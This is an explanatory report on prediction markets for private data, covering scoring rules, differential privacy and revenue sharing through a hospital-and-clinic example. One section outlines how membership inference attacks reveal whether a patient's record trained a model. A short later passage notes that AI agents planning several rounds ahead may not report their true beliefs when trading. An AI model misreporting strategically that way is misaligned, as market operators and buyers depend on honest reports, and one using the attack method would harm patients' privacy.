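# Markets for machine-learning predictions built on private data

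## What data holders can sell, and why selling is hard

In machine learning, a computer program finds patterns in recorded examples and applies them to new cases. Many of the most useful examples are private, such as hospitals' patient records and banks' payment histories. A market for predictions built on private data lets data holders (people or organisations with data that others want to learn from) earn money from what can be learned from their data, without giving the data away. The market's operator trains the model or passes payments between data holders and buyers, and often does both.

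In a hypothetical example, three hospitals in one region each hold the records of several thousand heart-failure patients. A small clinic nearby sees too few such patients to learn much from its own records. Before it sends a patient home, it wants to know how likely that patient is to be back in hospital within thirty days, and it would pay for each patient's prediction.

Someone first has to train a model, which is a program that makes predictions. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers inside the program, each bringing its outputs a little closer to what past records show. Given a patient's age, blood pressure and earlier admissions, the trained model outputs a number between 0 and 1, the predicted risk that the patient will return to the hospital. Loss measures how wrong the predictions are, so lower is better. One common loss is the squared difference between prediction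 and outcome. If the model predicts a risk of 0.8 and the patient does return (an outcome of 1), the loss is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If it had predicted 0.3, the loss would be 0.49.

A model can do well on the records it learned from by memorising them, so careful builders keep some records, called the test set, out of training and score the model on those. If a hospital's pay depends on how much its data lower the loss on this set, whoever picks the set partly determines the pay.

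### Raw data, models and single predictions

The hospitals could sell the clinic a copy of the raw records, which the clinic could use to train any model it liked without paying again. Or they could pool their records, train a model and sell that. The clinic could then run the model on its own computers as often as it wished, but would not receive any patient records. The hospitals could also keep both the records and the model, and sell single predictions. In this arrangement, called a per-query sale, the clinic sends in one patient's details and pays for the number it gets back.

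Researchers classify data products in slightly different ways. *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* (2026) names datasets and machine-learning models as the two prominent data products. *Multi-Party Data Pricing for Complex Data Trading Markets* (2025) adds query-based sales, in which buyers purchase only the data that interest them. *Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Cong, Luo and colleagues, 2021) classifies paid predictions as model sales and mentions a Google service that charged $0.0015 to classify an image. The clinic may not care much whether it gets the model or only its predictions, but the hospitals should care a good deal, because they can stop answering queries at any time but cannot take back a model they have handed over.

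A per-query market also needs two prices. The clinic pays the operator for predictions, and the operator pays the hospitals for the data that improved them. Cong and colleagues treat these as separate problems with separate techniques, but note that they are linked because a model's revenue limits both how much its builder can spend on data and how much there is to share out afterwards.

### Arrow's disclosure paradox

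In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow described the central difficulty of selling information. A buyer does not know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". Before paying for the hospitals' records, the clinic would want to check that the diagnoses are right and that the patients resemble its own. The sure way to check is to look through the full files, but the clinic could then keep a copy and train on it without paying.

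Showing buyers a sample of the data is of limited help because the sample has some value to them even if the sale falls through, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes. A test drive, by contrast, shows only that the car runs, which is useless to someone who doesn't buy it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, call the whole problem the verification paradox and add a second obstacle, legal opacity. A clinic can't tell from reading a patient file whether the patient consented to this use of it, and may not be able to find out by investigating further.

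Arrow suggested that buyers who can't judge information before buying it may go by the average value of such information in the past. A hospital with unusually good records then has reason not to sell, because it would get only an average price, while a hospital with careless records has reason to accept. Even an honest description of the data would not set one price for everybody, because the value of extra data depends on what the buyer already has. *Selling Training Data* (2026) builds its model around this point. The buyer knows how well a model trained on his own data performs, but the seller has to design her offers without knowing this.

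Arrow noted that most of the paradox would vanish if the seller could keep property rights in the use of the information. Selling predictions per query partly achieves this by technical means. The clinic can buy a few hundred predictions, wait thirty days and calculate the loss itself, while the hospitals risk only those predictions.

More recently, *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way for a buyer to inspect an invention before paying, without being able to take it. In the paper's model, a seller can realise only a fraction α₀ of an invention's value alone and needs a buyer for the rest. The buyer could take anything she disclosed without paying, so she discloses nothing and earns only her fraction, while the buyer earns zero. Under the proposal, each side sends an AI agent into trusted hardware, a processor that isolates a program and its data from the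 machine's owner and can attest to what it runs. The agents examine the invention and negotiate a price. If they agree, the hardware releases the invention and the payment together; if not, it deletes everything. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the seller gets (1 + α₀)/2 of the value. A seller who could realise 40% alone would get 70%, and the buyer 30%.

The seller can safely disclose the whole secret only if it is worth less than a threshold, which depends on the penalty for breaking into the hardware and the chance of getting caught. Above that threshold, the seller can safely disclose only part of it. The agents must also be able to judge the data's quality, which is difficult with messy hospital records. After the sale, the buyer has an ordinary copy that the hardware no longer protects.

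### What happens after the first sale

Data are also hard to sell because many people can use them at once without using them up. Arrow saw that any one buyer can therefore reproduce the information cheaply and end the seller's monopoly.

*Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) models how much resale reduces a seller's earnings. One seller faces two buyers, each of whom values the information at 1. If neither can resell it, each bargains separately with the seller and pays ½, so she earns 1 in total. If they can resell it, then once the first buyer has the information, the second can get it from either of two sellers, and the price he pays falls towards 0 as opportunities to trade become more frequent. A buyer who foresees this and expects that he could be second has no reason to pay more to be first, so the seller earns almost nothing. She can still secure one payment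 of ½ by refusing to deal with one buyer until the other has paid. However many buyers there are, her earnings in the limit of frequent trading never exceed what the information is worth to a single buyer.

The same paper describes how she can avoid this problem by collecting the money first. Before anyone receives the information, she sells worthless tokens to every buyer but one. The buyer without a token must pay a real price for the information, so buyers pay for tokens to avoid that position, and the seller earns about as much as if resale were impossible. These results assume that everyone can trade with everyone else and that no contract or copyright prevents resale. A hospital and a clinic would sign a contract, so the theorem is best read as showing how much the seller's earnings depend on being able to enforce it.

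The risk also differs between goods. A buyer can resell raw records or a model at full value. A prediction about one patient is of little use to anyone except the people treating that patient, which is a good argument for selling predictions per query. Some risk remains, however, because any productive use of information inevitably reveals some of it, as Arrow observed, and a buyer who collects enough predictions can try to train a copy of the model from them.

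But he also noted that once information exists and costs nothing to pass on, it is most efficient to give it to everyone free. Each protection for the hospitals' income therefore keeps the predictions from some clinic that could have used them. The argument for protection is that without it, some of the data would never be collected or shared.

### What a good market would need

For the hospitals and the clinic to trade on terms they could all accept, the market would have to meet six conditions:

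- Honest contributions. Each hospital should do best by supplying its real records with care. A payment rule that makes honest participation each participant's best choice, under stated assumptions, is incentive-compatible.
- Voluntary participation. No hospital should expect to be worse off for having joined.
- A bounded budget. The operator must know in advance the most it can owe, and it cannot go on paying out more than fees and any subsidy bring in.
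- Input privacy. Nobody who takes part in the computation sees the others' raw data.
- Output privacy. The published result does not let an observer work back to the data behind it.
- Proof of delivery. The clinic needs evidence that its number came from the model it paid for and not from some cheaper substitute.

The terms for the two kinds of privacy come from Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, apply the idea of proof to a model that has passed an audit, whose users may want to know that their predictions come from it. Cong and colleagues would add to the list that contributors should receive fair shares of the revenue, and that buyers should not be able to avoid the price of an expensive product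 by combining cheaper ones.

These conditions conflict. The operator can most easily check that a hospital's records are genuine by reading them, which breaks input privacy. Trask and colleagues compare this to showing a driver's licence. A doorman needs to know only that the holder is old enough, but he also sees everything else printed on the card, and a date of birth cut out of it would convince nobody. Bringing in a trusted auditor means that one more party sees everything. Trask and colleagues think these barriers are less fundamental than they look, since cryptography can prove a single fact about a document and keep the rest hidden. That is true in principle, but it leaves open how much computation the method would need for a model of useful size.

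### How the output can leak when the inputs are safe

Suppose the hospitals offer to answer simple counting questions about their patients using secure computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Someone at the clinic asks how many patients in the three hospitals have a diagnosis of alcohol dependence, and then how many do if Mr X is left out. The answers are 412 and 411, so the clinic learns that Mr X has the diagnosis. Input privacy has still held perfectly, because no hospital has seen another's records and the clinic has seen no records at all.

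In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) use such a pair of questions, with sickle cell trait as the secret, to show that allowing only questions about large groups does not protect privacy. Encryption would not help either, because the breach "arises from correct operation of the database", as Dwork writes in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*.

Selling predictions instead of answers to counting questions can still leak private data. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes the standard method. The attacker trains imitation models on records he controls, compares their confidence on records they were and were not trained on, and trains a classifier to detect the same difference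 in the target model. The attack is easier when the patient group is small, because models trained on few records tend to memorise them. Every patient in the three hospitals' training data has heart failure, so finding out that a patient's record is in the data reveals their diagnosis.

Keeping the model itself private is not a full defence, because many of these attacks need only its outputs, as *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) points out. The paper also cautions that detecting whether a patient's data was used in training does not in itself prove harm. An attacker who must already know most of a patient's history to run the test has less to gain than one who needs only an age and a postcode.

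### Differential privacy

The usual remedy for leaking outputs is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result. It works by adding randomness. In the definition that Dwork and Roth give, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results and every two databases x and y that differ in at most one record,

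Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing any one patient's record can raise the probability of any given outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ.

An old survey technique satisfies the definition. Each person who gets an embarrassing yes-or-no question secretly flips a coin. If it lands tails, he answers truthfully. If it lands heads, he flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability ¾, and someone whose true answer is no says it with probability ¼. For either answer, the two people's probabilities differ by a factor of 3, so ε is ln 3, about 1.1, and δ is 0. A "yes" doesn't prove that a person's true answer is yes, but the researcher can still estimate the true share of yeses by doubling the fraction who said "yes" and subtracting ½.

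A smaller ε means more privacy and less accurate results. The allowance δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of patients, because at about that size a hospital could publish a few patients' records in full and still meet the definition. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's advice on judging such guarantees.

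The epsilons add up, which is a problem for a market that sells answers one at a time. One answer at ε = 0.1 changes probabilities by a factor of at most 1.105. A hundred such answers bring the simple total to 10 and the maximum factor to about 22,000, which guarantees almost nothing. Sharper accounting gives a better bound than the simple sum, but the protection still weakens with each answer. The hospitals can avoid this accumulation by adding the randomness during training. Dwork and Roth prove that further computation on a differentially private result cannot weaken the guarantee, as long as it does not go back to the data. The hospitals could then sell any number of predictions from the model without further weakening the privacy of the patients in the training data, but the predictions would be less accurate.

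Differential privacy's guarantee covers one record at a time, and for a group of k records the simple version weakens from ε to kε. A hospital with thousands of patients therefore cannot use it to hide what its records show as a whole, and would not want to, because the clinic is paying for that information. For the same reason, it does not stop a buyer from copying the model, so patients' privacy and the hospitals' commercial interest need separate protections.

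### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether such a market can work, each covering a different part of the question. A theorem about payments or prices can establish whether people would profit from lying or bargain-hunting, given certain assumptions about what they know and want, but real hospitals may not fit those assumptions. Timings of cryptographic systems show how much time it takes to hide data for a particular model on particular machines. Attack experiments can prove that a system leaks but not that it is secure, since another attacker might succeed where the one tested failed. A working prototype shows whether the parts fit together. Case reports show what real organisations were willing to sign, though failures are published less often than successes. Market records give the prices that buyers paid. Evidence on who ends up with the data and the profits comes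 from economic models and market surveys. The models' results depend heavily on assumptions about competition and privacy, and the surveys' results depend heavily on which deals the parties chose to make public.

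## Theorems on paying contributors for better predictions

Suppose the three hospitals take turns improving one shared model, and the operator wants to pay each hospital for its improvement. Most of the theory uses a payment rule that began as a way to pay people for forecasts.

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability he gave to the outcome that occurred. The rule is proper if he expects to earn the most by reporting what he believes. One proper rule pays him the logarithm of the probability he gave to that outcome. With several forecasters, however, the operator gets several different forecasts and has to pay for all of them. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) addresses both problems with a market scoring rule, which keeps a single public forecast that anyone may replace. Whoever replaces it receives the score of the new forecast minus the score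 of the old one. Each forecaster therefore pays the score owed to the previous one, and the operator pays only the last.

An ordinary betting market needs two parties willing to bet against each other. If only one hospital knows anything about heart failure, nobody else has a good reason to take the other side. Under Hanson's rule, the operator always takes the other side, even at a loss, so the market can work with only one informed hospital.

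### Paying for the drop in loss

Abernethy and Frongillo (2011), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, extended the rule from forecasts to machine-learning models. They wanted to improve on contests such as the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million to the first team to cut Netflix's prediction error by 10%. A team that cut the error by 9.9% would not have won the $1 million, and competing teams had reason to hide their methods from each other.

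In their alternative, the operator publishes a model and anyone may post a change to it. Once posting closes, the operator reveals the test set and pays each contributor the loss before its change minus the loss after it. Suppose the hospitals' shared model starts with a loss of 0.50:

| Contributor | Loss before | Loss after | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.50 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
| Hospital B | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
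| Hospital C | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.20 |

Hospital B made the model worse, so it owes money. The payments add up to

(0.50 − 0.35) + (0.35 − 0.40) + (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30.

The losses in the middle cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. At $100,000 per unit of loss, the operator pays $30,000 in total. It would pay the same if thirty hospitals had made the same total improvement in smaller steps. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) proves the equivalent result for forecasts, that the total cost depends only on the first and last reports. Before anyone contributes, the operator can therefore work out the most it could owe and choose a rate per unit of loss that fits its budget.

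The rule rewards honesty because a hospital cannot change the loss it inherits. It can raise its expected pay only by lowering the expected loss after its own change. Abernethy and Frongillo prove that a contributor who knows the distribution of the test data maximises expected profit by moving to the model with the lowest expected loss. A hospital with nothing to add can join without risk, since it receives zero if it leaves the model alone.

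The operator takes a deposit with each change to make sure contributors like Hospital B pay what they owe. In Abernethy and Frongillo's example of linear regression, the deposit is proportional to how far the contributor moves the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The operator can give the first few contributors vouchers, at its own expense, to attract people who hesitate to risk their own money.

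The payments also partly insure the operator against bad contributions. Suppose each unit of loss costs the operator $100,000 in poor decisions, and it pays contributors at half that rate for reducing the loss. In the example, it pays them $15,000 and bears $20,000 in remaining losses, for a total of $35,000, compared with $50,000 without the contributors. If they had instead raised the loss to 0.60, they would have owed the operator $5,000, reducing its total cost from $60,000 to $55,000. If the operator paid the full $100,000 rate, its total would be $50,000 whatever the contributors did. It therefore gains from an improvement only if it pays less than the improvement is worth.

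The order of contributions affects how much each contributor earns. If Hospitals A and C hold similar records, whichever posts first collects most of the value, and the other can add little improvement. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging each contributor's improvement over all orders of joining, but it requires much more computation.

### A market that accepts records as well as models

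A hospital may have thousands of useful records but not know how to improve a model with them. *A Market Framework for Eliciting Private Data* (Waggoner, Frongillo and Abernethy, 2015) describes a market in which participants can submit either a change to the model or a single record.

The model in this market is a function f, which gives a score f(x, y) to every combination of a patient's details x and an outcome y. A higher score means a more likely outcome. The model turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

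p(y | x) = e^f(x, y) / (sum of e^f(x, y′) over all possible outcomes y′).

The market's cost function, C_x(f), is the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. A contributor who changes f by an amount df is in effect buying shares in the outcomes whose scores it raises and selling shares in those it lowers. After trading ends, the operator draws a test patient with details x and outcome y, and the contributor receives

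df(x, y) − [C_x(f + df) − C_x(f)].

The first term is what its shares turned out to be worth, and the bracket is what they cost. Substituting the formula for p reduces the whole expression to

log( p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x) ).

This again equals the loss before minus the loss after, if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome. If the test set has many patients, the operator pays the average over them.

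Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, shows the budget limit. Let y be 1 if the patient returned to hospital and −1 if not. The model multiplies each of the patient's details by a weight and adds up the results to get θ·x, where θ is the list of weights. The score is then y(θ·x). With all weights at zero, every patient has a predicted risk of ½. A contributor who moves the weights from zero to θ receives

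log 2 − log(1 + e^(−2y θ·x)).

The second logarithm is always positive, so the payment is below log 2, about 0.69. The intermediate terms cancel when the payments are added, so the total paid to all contributors has the same limit. An operator that pays $100,000 per unit never owes more than about $69,000 in total.

A hospital expects the most profit when it reports the risk it believes. Suppose the current prediction for a patient is 0.5 and the hospital believes the true risk is 0.8. If it moves the prediction to 0.8, it gains log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if the patient returns and loses 0.92 if not, for an expected profit of 0.19. Exaggerating to 0.95 lowers the expected profit to 0.05, and moving only to 0.6 lowers it to 0.10.

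A contributor's losses have no such limit. A contributor who moves the same patient's predicted risk from 0.5 to 0.001 loses 6.2 if the patient returns, about nine times the most that anyone could win. Hanson's rule requires a deposit large enough to cover the worst case, so an operator would have to demand large deposits or forbid extreme predictions.

### Selling one record as one training step

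Many models learn by gradient descent, which takes one record at a time and moves the model a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on that record fastest. Waggoner and colleagues let a data holder sell a record by making that step as a trade. For a record with details x and outcome y, the market buys a small number η of shares in y and sells η shares across all outcomes in proportion to their current probabilities.

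Suppose the model gives a patient a 0.30 risk of returning, and a hospital's record shows that the patient did return. The trade raises the score for returning and lowers the score for not returning, each by 0.7η. If the model had already given a risk of 0.95, each change would have been only 0.05η. A surprising record therefore leads to a larger bet than one the model predicts well. Waggoner and colleagues use a kernel, a function that measures how alike two records are, so that one patient's record can improve predictions for others. A sale then changes predictions most for the patients who most resemble the one in the record.

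The sale has a positive expected profit if the step is small enough, the record comes from the same population as the test patients, and the model has not already learned from it. A hospital for veterans could supply accurate records and still lose money on a test set made up mostly of young women, because the rule rewards data that improve predictions on the test set.

### Hiding each trade behind noise

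Anyone can query the model just before and after a trade, and the difference may reveal the record that a hospital sold. Waggoner and colleagues therefore designed a private version of the market, which hides the true model and publishes a copy with random noise added. The copy satisfies differential privacy for each trade. The operator still sees every trade, so the design protects output privacy but not input privacy.

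Adding separate noise to every trade would work badly because the final model would depend as much on the noise as on the data. Adding fresh noise to each published version would also work badly. The first trade affects every later version, so an observer could average out the noise across versions unless the operator made it very large.

Waggoner and colleagues instead reuse noise across successive versions of the model. The operator groups the trades into blocks and adds noise to each block's total once. To publish the model after trade 13, it sums the noisy totals for trades 1–8, 9–12 and 13. To publish it after trade 14, it reuses the first two and adds a new noisy total for trades 13–14. With 1,000 trades, each version combines at most about ten noisy totals, and each trade enters only about ten of them. The noise therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of trades rather than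 the number itself.

The operator also has to cap the size of each trade, because the noise must be large enough to hide the largest trade allowed. A natural cap is one record per trade, which protects each patient but not a hospital's records as a whole.

The last setting is price sensitivity, which measures how much a trade of a given size can move the predictions. Lower sensitivity reduces the effect of both the noise and every real contribution, so more contributors have to agree before the predictions change. Halving the sensitivity also doubles the most that the operator can lose.

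### Traders who profit from the noise

Waggoner and colleagues said that their private market kept the original market's bounded budget. Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan (2016), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, showed that markets of this kind cannot keep a bounded budget if trading can continue indefinitely.

The proof uses a single trader who picks a target price, say 0.60, for a share that pays $1 if an event happens. He buys whenever the noise pushes the price below 0.60 and sells whenever it pushes the price above. If the event's true probability is 60%, he makes money on average from every correction. Because he is the only trader, all of his profit comes from the operator. The operator can limit its losses only by letting the noise fade to nothing, but without noise the latest trade is visible.

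In the proof, ε(t) is the privacy guarantee after t trades. To keep that guarantee, the noise must move the price noticeably in round t with a probability of at least about 1/(1 + e^ε(t)). Each such movement costs the operator at least some fixed amount, so the operator's expected loss is at least a constant times the sum of these probabilities. If e^ε(t) grows in proportion to t, the sum behaves like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which grows without limit. For the loss to stay bounded, e^ε(t) must grow faster than the number of trades. For example, a guarantee where e^ε(t) is 1,000 after 1,000 trades and 10,000 after 10,000 is very weak, but still too strong to combine with a bounded loss.

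The theorem assumes that the noise does not depend on the latest trade and that traders may buy fractions of a share. Cummings and colleagues considered requiring trades of at least one full share, but their preliminary simulations suggested that a trader could still make unlimited profits from standard kinds of noise. They also suggested a fee on each trade, and warned that a fee high enough to protect the operator might drive away informed traders.

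They had more success with a market that has no running price. Each participant submits one probability and one stake, and the operator moves money from worse forecasters to better ones, adding some randomness to the payments. With ε = 1, expected winnings are about 63% of what they would be without privacy. This design hides the forecasts but not the stakes. Payments are close to their expected values only when there are many participants with stakes of similar size, so in a market of three hospitals, each hospital's pay would depend largely on luck.

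### Fees and a growing market

Frongillo and Waggoner (2017), in *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets*, showed that a trading fee can offset the operator's losses from noise. A trader pays the fee before seeing the new noise that will follow his trade, so the operator can set it to cover, on average, whatever others will earn by betting against that noise. Someone with real information still profits if the published price is far enough from what he believes.

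With the fee, the operator's maximum loss grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of participants. Suppose a logarithmic market on one yes-or-no event starts at a price of 0.5, with $1 shares and at most one share per trade. If ε is 1 and the published price must stay within 0.05 of the true one with 95% probability, the formulas give a fee of 5 cents. The operator's maximum loss is then about $3,500 in a market built for 10,000 participants and about $6,900 in one built for a million.

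The privacy reduces accuracy, though. The theorem guarantees a profitable trade only to someone whose belief differs from the published price by more than twice the fee, which here is 10 percentage points. A hospital that believes the risk is 0.58 when the price is 0.50 may have no reason to trade. Each trade also moves the price very little. In the market for 10,000 participants, about 7,000 more people would have to buy than sell to move the price from 0.5 to 0.8. Three hospitals with several thousand patients each could move it that far only if most of their records pointed the same way.

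This first design still requires the operator to know the number of participants in advance, and its budget still grows. Frongillo and Waggoner's second design solves both problems by running the market in stages. When one stage fills up, the next opens at the same price with room for four times as many participants. Only a limited number of people can profit by correcting a wrong price. If many more than that trade, some of them must be wrong about the price, and their fees leave the operator with a surplus. The surplus from each full stage covers the possible loss in the next, so the operator's total loss has a limit that does not depend on how many people trade.

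That limit can be high. With the same settings as before, the theorem's formula gives about $90,000 for a market in shares worth $1 each. The actual cost could be much lower, but an operator that wanted a guarantee would have to set aside the full amount.

Frongillo and Waggoner only sketch a proof for markets that buy records, and the sketch covers kernel-based models with a finite number of possible outcomes. They leave for future work the case where contributors directly change a fixed list of weights, as in ordinary regression. The most practical version of the hospitals' market therefore has a theorem for its payments but not yet one that combines privacy with a bounded budget.

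### Who supplies the test data

All of these payments depend on a test set that contributors have not seen and cannot influence. An anonymous reviewer of *A Market Framework for Eliciting Private Data* called this a "pretty fundamental catch-22". An operator that already has the correct answers has less need to buy data, but without them it cannot yet tell what the data are worth. Scoring contributions on old cases would encourage people to invent records that match those cases, and paying for any record that changes the predictions would encourage them to submit nonsense. The reviewer concluded that only future cases would work as a test, and doubted that people would sell data for a payment that might be years away.

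The reply was that the market can calculate the trade and its cost immediately, and only the payoff has to wait for the test data. No seller is guaranteed a profit, so people should sell only if they expect their data to help. The reply also noted that people already use forecasting platforms where some payments come years later.

The objection is more serious when the outcomes a model predicts take longer to be known. The payment rule suits predictions of readmission within thirty days, because every month brings a new batch of patients with known outcomes. Abernethy and Frongillo describe how an operator could ask for predictions on a large batch of cases and pay on a small part of it as the outcomes arrive. The operator wouldn't reveal in advance which part, so contributors would have to do well on the whole batch. For a model of ten-year survival, the hospitals would have to wait a decade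 with their deposits tied up.

Fresh test data can also be untrustworthy. In the hospitals' market, the contributors themselves record who was readmitted. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) studies a related problem, in which two people trade on an outcome that their own votes decide. The first person sets a price that reflects the expected result unless the second is likely enough to trade, in which case the first chooses a price that lets the two of them split a profit at the operator's expense. In one example with a quadratic scoring rule, a chance of about 5% that the second will trade is enough.

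The operator could use the clinic's patients as the test set instead. But if the clinic's bill depended on how much the model had improved, the clinic would gain by choosing patients for whom the model had improved little. The safest source of test data would be an organization with no money at stake, such as a public registry that records readmissions for other reasons.

### Waiting and bluffing

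The proof that contributors do best by reporting honestly also assumes that each acts only once. Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues (2020) state in *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* that if participants arrive in a fixed order and each arrives only once, reporting one's true belief is the best choice whatever the others do. If a participant can return, honest reporting may no longer be the best choice.

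In the simplest case, Hospital A trades, then Hospital B, then A again. On its first turn, A might withhold information or even post a change it knows is wrong. If B trusted the false change and built on it, the loss would rise further, and A would collect a large payment for repairing the damage. But B would learn to expect this. Anunrojwong and colleagues prove that in equilibrium, where each side correctly anticipates the other's strategy, A's first report is always equivalent to an honest forecast based on some or none of its information. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) also cites earlier work on a restricted setting in which nobody misreports in equilibrium. Withholding is therefore a more persistent problem than lying, at least among participants as sophisticated as those in the models.

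*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) shows that whether A gains by withholding depends on how its information combines with B's. Suppose the two hospitals hold similar records, so that either set alone would cut the loss from 0.50 to 0.25 and adding the second would cut it only to 0.23. The first to contribute earns 0.25 and the second 0.02, so each hospital wants to go first. Now suppose that A knows which patients take one drug, B knows which take another, and only the combination is dangerous. Either list alone cuts the loss from 0.50 to 0.48, but both together cut it to 0.20. The first contributor earns 0.02 and the second 0.28, so each hospital prefers to wait for the other to contribute.

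Chen and Waggoner call the first kind of information substitutes and the second kind complements. They prove that in every equilibrium, traders reveal what they know immediately if their information is strong substitutes, and delay as long as possible if it is strong complements. They extend the analysis to models of machine-learning contests, including Abernethy and Frongillo's. They also find that, in general, the scoring rule cannot be designed to turn any given set of information into substitutes.

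Combining different kinds of records is one of the main reasons to build a market in private data, but contributors who hold different kinds may delay. A hospital, a pharmacy chain and a maker of fitness trackers might each wait for the others to contribute first, whereas three hospitals with similar heart-failure patients would probably hurry to contribute.

Hanson acknowledged in a footnote to his 2003 paper that his analysis ignored this kind of strategy. He argued that if trading reaches a point where nobody expects further changes, the final forecast should still be the one each person would honestly report. On that view, strategy only delays the information. A clinic that buys predictions before then would still be paying for a worse model than the hospitals could have given it.

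Ordinary prediction markets have an encouraging record. Hanson cites the Iowa Electronic Markets, whose forecasts of US presidential elections were more accurate than major polls in about three-quarters of comparisons, and markets inside Hewlett-Packard that beat the official sales forecast six times out of eight. Prices in these markets were informative even though traders could return as often as they liked. However, the markets forecast only a few public events and did not involve selling private data such as medical records.

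*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) studies Hanson's logarithmic rule with AI agents as the traders. The agents each start with £1,000 and take turns buying or selling shares in a yes-or-no question. The paper notes that a trader will move the price until it matches its own belief if it is risk-neutral (cares only about average winnings) and considers only the current round. An AI agent that plans several rounds ahead does not meet the second condition.

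The simplest remedy is to let each data holder contribute only once, in an order the operator sets. Three hospitals that know one another could enforce this rule by contract. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed public rules. If a smart contract paid anyone who opened an account, the rule would be much harder to enforce, because one data holder could open several accounts.

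## Theorems on truthful sellers and fair shares of revenue

Once the clinic pays for predictions, the hospitals have to divide the money. One way is to pay each hospital for how much its data improves predictions on a test set, but that amount depends on who contributes first. Other rules split the revenue among all the hospitals at once. These rules have to account for the fact that a hospital may be tempted to submit copied or invented records, or to exaggerate the cost of sharing its records.

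### Shapley shares and copied data

The Shapley value, which averages contributions over all orders of joining, has an exact formula. If v(S) is the revenue that a group S of hospitals could earn with its combined data, and there are n hospitals, then hospital i receives

φ(i) = sum over all groups S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

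Suppose Hospitals A and B hold identical data, worth 1 whether one hospital contributes it or both do. Whichever joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½ on average over the two possible orders. A simpler rule, called leave-one-out, pays each hospital the value that would be lost without its data. It would pay both hospitals nothing, because either one's data could replace the other's.

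The Shapley value is the only rule that pays out the whole revenue, pays equal contributors equally, pays nothing for useless data, and gives each seller the same total whether the revenue from two tasks is divided together or separately. But it rewards copying. If Hospital A enters its records again under another name, each of the three identical entrants gets ⅓, so Hospital A collects ⅔ and Hospital B only ⅓, although the predictions are no better. With nine extra copies, Hospital A would collect 10/11.

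### Bidding for accuracy

The copying example comes from *A Marketplace for Data*, in which Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019) designed a complete market around it. They start from the premise that a buyer usually knows what better predictions are worth but not whose data would produce them. A logistics company, for example, might offer $1,000 for each percentage point of improvement in its demand forecasts without knowing which shops' foot-traffic records would help.

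In the hospitals' case, the market would work as follows:

1. The operator sets a price per point of accuracy.
2. The clinic brings a prediction task, with some past outcomes, and bids what a point of accuracy is worth to it.
3. If the bid is below the price, the operator degrades the data by adding noise or blanking out part of it. The further the bid falls short, the worse the data.
4. The operator trains a model on the data, measures the gain in accuracy and charges for it.
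5. The operator divides the payment among the hospitals and adjusts the price for the next buyer.

The clinic receives only predictions and never the records. If G(z) is the gain it would get by bidding z, a clinic that bids b pays

b × G(b) − ∫₀ᵇ G(z) dz.

The economist Roger Myerson devised this payment rule for auctions. Suppose a point is worth $60 to the clinic, the price is $100 per point, and undegraded data would add 20 points. Suppose also that the gain rises in proportion to the bid until the bid reaches the price.

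| Bid per point | Points gained | Worth to the clinic | Payment | Clinic's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 8 | $480 | $160 | $320 |
| $60 | 12 | $720 | $360 | $360 |
| $80 | 16 | $960 | $640 | $320 |

The clinic does best by bidding its true value. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a payment rule can ensure this if and only if more noise never improves the predictions. They also assume that the clinic buys once, describes its task honestly and does not care who else buys. The last assumption is more realistic for a clinic than for a hedge fund, which might pay extra to be the only buyer.

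The operator picks each price from a list of candidates. After each sale, it calculates what every candidate would have earned from that buyer and becomes more likely to pick the ones that would have earned more. If bids have an upper limit and small price changes have small effects on revenue, the average revenue shortfall compared with the best fixed price shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log N / N), where N is the number of buyers. Four times as many buyers would cut the shortfall to a little over half its size.

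The benchmark is the best single price for all the data together. Separate prices for each seller's data could earn more. For example, if heart-failure records helped only one type of buyer and diabetes records only another, the operator would want to charge each type what the records it needed were worth. Agarwal and colleagues chose a single price because the known methods for learning separate prices become unworkable as the number of sellers grows.

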